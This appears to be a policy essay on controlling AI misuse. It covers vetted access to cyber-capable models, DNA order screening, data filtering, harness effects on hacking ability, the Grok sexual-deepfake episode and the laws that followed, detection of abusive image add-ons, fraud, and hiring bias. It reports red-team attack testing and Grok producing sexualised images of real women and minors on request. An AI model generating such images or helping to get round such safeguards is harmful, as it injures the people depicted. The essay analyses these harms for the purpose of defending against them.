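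The programmer who wants to test the repair to her own web server could apply for Defense Access and might have an answer in two days. With that access, she could use the model to check whether the flaw was still there. If she wanted a complete working exploit, she would need Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. If the server belonged to a client, she would need separate approval for outside work.

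### OpenAI's scheme, and who is left out

OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It originally objected to Anthropic's kind of selection, and in April its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that a computer could apply to thousands of people. It also offered its most trusted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less that could examine finished software for flaws without the source code.

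The scheme is now part of a product called Daybreak, and has become more like Anthropic's. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only approved organisations can get Daybreak Red. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which an identity check can't determine. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but have the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Organisations with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

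To join OpenAI's trusted cyber access program, an individual must be an adult, pay for a subscription, and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The identity check covers a government document and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. The key makes it harder for an intruder to get around the vetting by taking over a trusted account.

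Both schemes exclude some people with good reasons to seek access. Students under 18 can't join OpenAI's, and neither can people in regions where the company doesn't offer it. OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its own process and told them to reapply, without promising to restore it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can withdraw access at its discretion.

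An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spies or police. A competent security firm may therefore be refused access because of the country it works in. Export officials treat buyers of machine tools in a similar way, but they act for a public authority, whereas Anthropic is a private company.

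Neither company has published how many applications it rejects, how many vetted users later misused their access, or how many defenders gave up on applying, so it's hard to judge whether the tiers are set correctly. Exclusion probably hurts freelancers and small firms most, since they have less paperwork to show and often look after systems that no large security team protects.

### Access for biologists

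Biologists have waited longer than security researchers for adjusted safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to offer a small number of researchers a version without the biology filters but with the hacking filters still on. Keeping the hacking filters is sensible, because vaccine research doesn't require exploits. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply for adjusted safeguards.

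OpenAI limits its biology programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls before approving it. It makes sense to vet the institution as well as the scientist, since a university has a safety committee, locked laboratories and people who will notice if dangerous material goes missing. But this approach excludes independent researchers and small start-ups, some of whom do useful work.

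A developer can also let customers benefit from a model without letting them question it. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Claude Security, which searches a company's code for flaws, on Mythos 5. Customers get descriptions of the flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user has less opportunity to steer a model when the only output is a repair. The protection isn't complete, because a description of a flaw in widely used software could also help someone attack others who run it. But this approach avoids having to guess a user's intentions from a conversation, and it would suit many small firms that could never pass the checks for Red Team Access.

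### Screening orders for DNA

A scientist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it online from a company that makes it. Before shipping, the company can check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. These checks work the same way whether the customer consulted a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Most DNA orders that match a dangerous organism come from scientists who study it, so the company has to ask about the buyer's institution and purpose. This is much easier than judging a stranger's prompt, because the customer has a delivery address and has to wait for the parcel anyway. Many of the largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. But screening takes time and money, so competitors that don't screen can sell faster and more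 cheaply.

Governments have been slow to make everyone do it:

- **United States.** A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The framework never covered private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would make screening compulsory for sellers.
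- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, but made it voluntary.
- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would put legal duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern, and on those that sell machines for making it.

A laboratory that owns one of these machines doesn't need to send its orders to anybody, so the check would have to be built into the machine, as with 3D printers and gun parts.

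Researchers have also found weaknesses in the screening itself. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of toxins. After the makers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The updates took months of private cooperation between competitors, which was possible because such software has only a few makers.

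A compulsory rule would therefore need to require regular tests with disguised orders as well as screening. Even so, screening places a small burden on a fairly small number of companies, and hardly any on the public. It is hard to justify blocking millions of biology questions while letting the suppliers of the physical material skip screening.

### Do found flaws get fixed?

The equivalent defence against hacking is to repair flaws before attackers use them. Somebody finds a flaw, tells the software's maintainers privately, and waits while they write and test a patch to correct it. Then everybody who runs the software has to install the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend largely on people.

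In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% therefore had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been fixed without the ledger being updated yet, and some reports were probably recent. But thousands of reports at once are a heavy load for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

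OpenAI says its Codex Security product had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws by April 2026. The company didn't say how many serious flaws the product had found, so this figure can't be compared with the earlier one. Codex Security proposes a fix with each flaw it reports, which saves maintainers some of the work.

In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help to secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The credits pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but a volunteer still has to read each patch and make sure it doesn't break something else, and the shortage is mostly of volunteers' time.

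Publishing a patch can show attackers where the old flaw was, and they can exploit it on any device that hasn't been updated. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. A hospital that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks. Faster patching would shorten that exposure without anyone having to decide which users of a model are honest, but a faulty update can stop medical equipment or a payment system. Ordinary devices therefore need automatic updates, while organisations that run such critical systems need tested backups and spare staff.

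### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use this time to prepare because they know what criminals will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and a government can watch them, but that matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. If a government wants to stop anyone from getting a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to deal with a few large companies in the first year, then with many small ones, and eventually with people who own a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons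 needing less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

Toner was answering a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks these measures can lengthen the buffer, for example by keeping a new ability off the open market for a few months, but that a permanent ban would become more intrusive and less effective. Better forecasts would also lengthen it, because preparation could start earlier. Her suggestions for using the time include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses.

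As she admits, the buffer may be too short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average; in 2024 it had estimated about a year. Rescorla, writing in July 2026, puts the lag at six months to a year for the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, but notes that two recent releases compete with the leaders on some tasks. These estimates rest on general benchmarks, and the lag in hacking or biology could be quite different.

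Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Rescorla's range holds for hacking, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. In November, VulnCheck found fixes recorded for one in 23 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Anyone with such an open-weight model could look for the remaining flaws without having to get past a filter or risk losing an account. Restricting Mythos was still worthwhile because it gave maintainers several extra months to make repairs. At the present rate, though, fixing the remaining flaws will take much longer than that.

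### Removing knowledge before release

Since users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, the developer's last chance to act is before release. One precaution is to train a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking and then test it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. That version was still weaker than o3, which the company already offered to customers, so OpenAI released the models. Such a test can underestimate the danger, because someone may later find a more effective method than the developer tried, and by then nobody can withdraw the model.

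Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no noticeable loss of general ability. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models resisted far better than ones protected by the usual methods, which are applied after training.

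In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so the models lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. The filtering worked better on larger models. On medicine, the largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

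Those results are the most encouraging evidence for safeguards on open-weight models, but filtering has limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine can look it up. More capable models may also work out information that was filtered from their training data. Mythos 5 beat the specialised protein software by general reasoning about biology, without any training on the task. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it, and a company that sells to drug makers or competes on biology benchmarks has a commercial reason not to.

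Filtering suits biology much better than hacking. Detailed knowledge about making pathogens dangerous is a small part of science that most users will never need, whereas defenders against hacking need the same knowledge as attackers.

### What restricting the model leaves out

Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting a model is necessary but not enough, because what an attacker can do depends on the whole system, including the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. They tested a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, on a program with nine planted flaws. The model found all nine when its harness included hand-written tools for detecting flaws. Without those tools, it found none by a strict test and two by a looser one.

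The experiment supports the claim that test results credited to a model often come from its harness, but it is weaker evidence that small models are dangerous. Most of the skill came from the people who wrote the tools, who knew what kind of flaw to look for. A novice with the same small model would have got almost nowhere. So limiting access to the strongest models still matters for people who lack expertise, even if a professional can manage without those models.

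Other work they cite should worry anyone relying on the adaptation buffer. In a system called AgentFlow, a program kept rewriting the harness around an open-weight model. After seven days on 192 processors, the system had found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. On a separate set of 89 tasks, one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. An open-weight model that looked safe in its developer's tests can therefore become much more capable later without any change to its weights.

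Tests can also overstate how much harmful help a model gives. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attack prompts to each of two older models. An automated judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who read those answers found nothing usable. For GPT-4o, the person found usable harmful content in about 46%. Only one person made these judgements, though three automated graders using a looser standard ranked the two models the same way. A government that acts on the automated judge's figure may shut down a model that gave no usable help. The dispute behind the June export order was partly about this problem.

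Riegler and colleagues would make whoever builds the harness responsible for testing the complete system, because the builder controls it and can foresee what it will do. Under EU law, a company that assembles a hacking agent from someone else's model may count as neither a provider nor a deployer. A testing duty would reach firms that sell security agents, which have customers and a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a criminal who builds a harness at home around a downloaded model. The useful controls against that person don't depend on the model. They are installing software patches and, in biology, having suppliers check orders.

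## Should sexual deepfakes be stopped when they are made or when they are shared?

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. A fake nude photograph can hurt its subject as soon as another person sees it, so there is little time to prevent harm once a model has produced it. By contrast, someone who gets a list of software flaws from a model still has to carry out a break-in.

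### What Grok did

Elon Musk owns both the social network X and xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. In late 2025 any X user could reply to a photo somebody had posted, tag @Grok and ask for an altered version, which Grok then published under the original post. During December more and more users asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, simple requests were enough and users had no safeguards to get round.

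xAI did have rules. Its usage policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, and its terms made users responsible for what Grok produced. On 3 January 2026 Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, TechSpot reported. All of this was use-side control.

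In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok posted under those rules between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for subject, and used Google's Gemini model to classify them. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

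The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it believed Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could put it outside that range.

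The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to identify sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Converted to daily rates, the three estimates range from roughly 160,000 to 270,000 images, which is close agreement for studies with different definitions.

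None of the counts measured consent, and some people surely asked for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud also looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post.

### What changed when xAI limited the model

On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The share of images requested by verified users rose from 22% to virtually all. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction without removing the ability to make the images. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would refuse requests for such images from places where they are illegal.

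By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from around half two weeks earlier. This is the best published measurement of how limiting a model affects sexual deepfakes, but it is rough. AI Forensics compared shares, not totals, so the number of such images may have fallen by more or less than the share did. The subscription rule also changed who was requesting images at about the same time as new safeguards changed what Grok would generate. The figures were collected too early to show anything about geoblocking, which users can often defeat by disguising their location. But the usage policy can't explain a fall that large, because it was in force throughout.

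The limits worked only where xAI applied them. Its separate image tool, Grok Imagine, could produce full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed such material, including deepfakes of politicians. On 20 January it reported that people could still get sexualised images of individuals from Grok. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the standalone app reportedly kept undressing real people in images after X had restricted the feature.

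Punishing users individually would have been a huge task. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 accounts in many countries, and the sample was a small fraction of the total.

### The American answer: publication and removal

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, deals with sharing by making it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to let people report such images, and to remove an image and its known copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the platform requirements and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the week they took effect. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate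 images* (2026) asks people to report any platform that misses the deadline.

The removal duty helps victims no matter which tool made the image, including a downloaded model that no company controls. It also works for real photographs, such as those a former partner might post. But the victim has to find the image first, and each request covers one image. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted over 320,000 more images during one 48-hour removal period.

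The Act covers fewer images than the public argument about Grok might suggest. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people typically read "intimate" to mean nude, which leaves out most bikini pictures. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it, or who frightens its subject merely by telling them it exists, may not have published anything, so the Act may not apply, although it does cover some threats to publish.

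Removal rules can also lead to over-blocking. A platform that has 48 hours to decide and faces no penalty for deleting too much will often delete without checking. Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups warned that people could use false complaints to remove lawful pictures or criticism.

### The British answer: making as well as sharing

In Britain, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offence before the Grok affair, and the offence covers AI-generated images. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one. Someone who asks Grok for such an image therefore commits a crime even if nobody else sees it. The government has also sought to ban some of the tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying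 an AI tool designed to make child abuse images. In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban nudification tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

A law against making sexual deepfakes is hard to enforce when people make them on their own computers. The crime is much easier to prove when a company has a log of the request, or when the request was public, as on X. The law may mainly affect people who would otherwise never have considered it a crime to make a fake picture.

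Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, had less power over the chatbot Grok than over its users. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January, then explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). The Act mainly regulates services where users see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet or letting other users see it, is generally outside the Act's duties on illegal content. If the image is pornographic, the provider has to check users' ages. So Ofcom could investigate whether Grok kept children from seeing pornography but not, under this Act, whether Grok should have refused to make an illegal image. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own inquiry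 into whether xAI had built in proper safeguards.

### The European answer: the system itself

The European Union went furthest towards stopping sexual deepfakes when they are made, with a ban on certain AI systems that began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act, from November 2025, did not include such a ban. The Council and Parliament both added one in March 2026, after the Grok affair, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

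The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibited practices. One concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. For each, the law sets separate tests for the provider and the deployer.

A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce such material, as a nudification app is. The second applies to general-purpose tools and has three conditions. The output must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, a user must be able to get it without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report. The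 recitals, which explain how to read the law, list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

An image generator is therefore not illegal just because somebody once gets around its safeguards with an elaborate trick, though its provider must respond after learning of the trick. A generator that makes undressed images of people on request is illegal even if its maker's terms forbid that use. The December version of Grok would have struggled to pass this test, because ordinary requests repeatedly produced such images.

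A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make such material, so accidental output doesn't count, and neither does using an unsafe generator for advertising pictures. Personal users don't count as deployers, so the ban doesn't cover a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, and national criminal law has to deal with him. A separate EU directive requires member states to punish people who create such images and then make them accessible to the public, and they have until June 2027 to comply. AI Forensics argues that creating the images should be punishable even without publication. These deepfakes were not yet a criminal offence on their own in Germany when AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* was published.

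In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the idea of the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for AlgorithmWatch, but wanted it drafted to spare legitimate uses. The final text excludes cartoons, medical images, clothes try-on programs that expose no intimate parts, and edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit. A company may still sell a tool meant for intimate images of real people if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

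The ban, which the Grok affair helped to bring about, also excludes realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts stay covered. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary bikini pictures or a large share of the images that researchers counted in January. AI Forensics had objected to definitions like this one, citing the example of a fake photo that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Legislators had reasons for the narrower definition, since filters can recognise nudity more consistently than humiliation, and a ban on unflattering pictures would cover satire. British law goes a little further, because an image can be intimate when the person wears only underwear.

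| Law | Making an image of an adult | Sharing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | A crime; platforms must remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Not covered |
| British law | A crime since February 2026, as is asking for one | A crime | Government announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Banned for deployers who intend it; personal users are outside the Act | Left to other laws | Banned if such images are the purpose, or are foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |

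National authorities enforce most of the European ban and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, as Kitson reports. The Commission enforces it where a very large platform such as X embeds the system. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, especially as the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). But fines have little effect on a site whose owner is anonymous or outside Europe. The Commission has therefore asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*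 (2026). Obscure sites need those companies to reach customers.

### Images of children

Consent is irrelevant in the law on child sexual abuse images, and in most countries possession alone is a crime. British law applies to such images whether or not a computer generated them. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

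American law is less settled, because of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court allowed bans on child pornography in 1982 largely because making it requires the abuse of a child. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to images that merely appear to show a minor. The court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a wholly virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". It rejected the government's argument that such images might encourage abusers. The ruling left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of real, identifiable children, which covers many deepfakes.

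Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of child sexual abuse, which applies even if no real child exists. The Constitution doesn't protect obscenity, but the Supreme Court made one exception in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), holding that the state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using the image model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of child sexual abuse. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge, citing *Stanley*, but kept the production and distribution charges. Prosecutors appealed.

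The premise of *Ashcroft* also looks weaker now. Stanford researchers reported in 2023 that a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that offenders now fine-tune models to depict particular children, including known victims. Making such an image does victimize a child, though a prosecutor who has only the finished picture may be unable to prove it.

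The First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so a developer can refuse to generate any sexual image of a child, real or invented, without a court first deciding which ones a state may punish. Legitimate users lose almost nothing from such refusals.

### Checking a model without making an image

Developers normally test a model's refusals by trying to get around them. Here that would mean trying to produce abuse images, and in the United States the attempt is illegal whatever the tester's motive. The European ban allows safety testing where national law provides a defence, and in November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test models. Developers can also reduce the need for testing by training an image model without sexual pictures, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3.

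The problem is harder for websites that host open-weight models. Their users share LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a large image model to a style or subject. Users of one such site, Civitai, have trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month. Some offenders make LoRAs to generate abuse images and can easily exchange them because the files are small.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include staff of the child-safety organisation Thorn, propose a way to screen these files without producing a picture. An image model of this type starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture appears. The method, Gaussian probing, attaches the LoRA to its base model, feeds in random noise with no prompt, and records the numbers inside one layer of the network at each step. It never converts them into an image. If H(t, j) stands for those numbers at step t for the j-th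 sample of noise, the file's signature is the average over all T steps and m samples:

signature = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H(t, j)

A simple classifier then learns to tell the signatures of harmful LoRAs from those of harmless ones. To develop the method, the researchers trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, for several base models. They varied the training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on them, and took 1,024 noise samples for each file. They also tested the classifier on LoRAs from public sites and on abuse LoRAs to which authorised bodies gave them lawful access, and report that it reliably detected both kinds of harmful file.

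A cruder classifier that looked directly at the LoRA's weights sometimes scored better than the researchers' method, but they found that it was partly recognising which set of pictures the LoRA was trained on. That clue disappears when an offender uses a new set. The researchers' method also kept working when they rescaled a file's weights, a simple way to disguise it.

The screen tests only whether somebody trained a file directly on the forbidden kind of image. Two files that each look harmless might still produce abuse images when combined, and merging models could have the same effect. If a site received 100,000 new files a month and the screen wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have about 1,000 harmless files to review, which is manageable for a large host but perhaps not for a volunteer one. The screen also doesn't check files that offenders send to each other privately.

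### Why a limit on the model suits this harm

By most of the tests that apply to other harms, sexual deepfakes are a good candidate for controls on the model itself. The damage is hard to undo once copies spread, and few people lose anything important if a general chatbot refuses to undress someone in a photograph. When the images are of children, making them is itself an offence.

A model has trouble telling whether an adult consented to a nude image, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a refusal of all nude images. The Grok case suggests that a model often has better evidence about consent than they assumed. Users replied to another person's post, with her photo attached, and asked Grok to remove her clothes. A system that refused such requests would make few mistakes, and the exceptions, such as performers who want nude pictures of themselves, could use a service that verifies consent.

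The usual objection to restricting one tool is that people will use another, since nudification sites existed long before Grok produced such images. In Oh's comparison, the other leading sites for these images averaged 79 an hour between them, according to TechSpot, against Grok's 6,700. The comparison counts only images that appeared online, so it misses any that people made and kept to themselves. Even so, it suggests that most of Grok's users had not been going to those sites, and that many acted because the tool was free, familiar and available with a single reply. Removing that convenience probably prevents a lot of harm, even while the alternatives remain available.

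Determined users have alternatives. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and quotes a post that invites people to see a neighbour without clothes. Neither the European rules for providers nor a filter on X will affect what someone makes with a downloaded model and the right LoRA. Once the picture reaches a group chat or a website, its subject still depends on the older remedies of a willing prosecutor and a platform that answers her request.

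## Which rules suit harmful advice, fraud, hiring decisions and election deepfakes?

The problem with a fake nude photograph is usually visible in the image itself. An email asking a clerk to pay an invoice reads the same whether or not the debt is real, and a job applicant's score of 71 out of 100 doesn't show whether the scoring is biased. Bad medical advice can injure someone who merely believes it. A fake recording of a politician may be a joke or a lie, depending on how someone presents it.

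### Fraud and the banks

American prosecutors mostly charge online fraud under the wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers any scheme to get money by deception through electronic messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.

The Federal Trade Commission has reversed its position on whether the law should also reach the supplier of the text. Rytr, a small company, sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, including experiences the user had never mentioned. In 2024 the commission accused Rytr of supplying the means for deception, and a settlement barred it from selling any review-writing service. Two commissioners dissented, partly because nobody had shown that a customer had posted a false review. In December 2025 the commission, by then chaired by one of the dissenters, set the order aside. Its separate rule against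 fake reviews still penalises businesses that write, buy or sell them. The later position makes sense for most writing tools, since many people want help with an honest review, but it is weaker for a tool that invents the customer's experience.

Controlling the tool also makes sense for voice cloning. A fraudster who copies a daughter's voice from a social media clip can phone her parents and ask for money. The cloning company could require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, which would take an honest customer about a minute. In 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful check on consent.

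Most other fraud has to move money through a bank. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore joined a video call with deepfakes of his company's executives and sent the fraudsters about $499,000. When they asked for more, he became suspicious and alerted his bank, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money within days. The engineering firm Arup fared worse in 2024, when an employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million in 15 transfers after a similar call and only later checked with head office.

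Britain gives banks a direct reason to stop payments to fraudsters. Since October 2024 they have had to repay most individuals whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, up to £85,000 per case, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The American protection against unauthorised charges generally doesn't cover money that a fraudster persuades a customer to send.

The British rule has clearly helped victims. Banks repaid about two-thirds of such losses in 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, and nearly nine-tenths of eligible losses in the first year of the compulsory one. The evidence that the rule prevents fraud is weaker. The industry body UK Finance reported fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the money lost rose 12% to £257.5 million. No published figures reliably separate scams that used AI from the rest.

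### Hiring

Discrimination in hiring often shows up only across many decisions, so a filter that checks one ranking at a time cannot detect it. Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 men and 200 women, and the employer interviews 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method disadvantages a group. The employer can still defend the method by showing that it measures something the job requires.

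Applicants can see even less of how hiring software works than the employer can. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered the rule by applying again with a later date of birth.

The main test of how hiring law applies to AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the screening to its software. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age claim on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide, but no court has found that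 the software discriminated. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

This makes the supplier subject to hiring law because it took part in the decision, and the law doesn't need to ban any particular output. Private suits like Mobley's have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal results without proof of intent.

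Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) support this focus on the decision in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They point out that a tool built to score applicants has one defined task, so evaluators can compare its predictions with known outcomes, limit the test to the uses it was built for, and repeat it. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so a rule for the model falls back on technical properties such as training compute, which don't correspond to any particular harm. They call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

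An employer who asks a chatbot to rank CVs seems best placed to test the ranking, since the developer has never seen the vacancy. But a shop with 20 applicants has too few to reveal any but the most obvious bias. A supplier that handles millions of applications has enough, which is a practical reason to hold companies like Workday responsible along with their customers.

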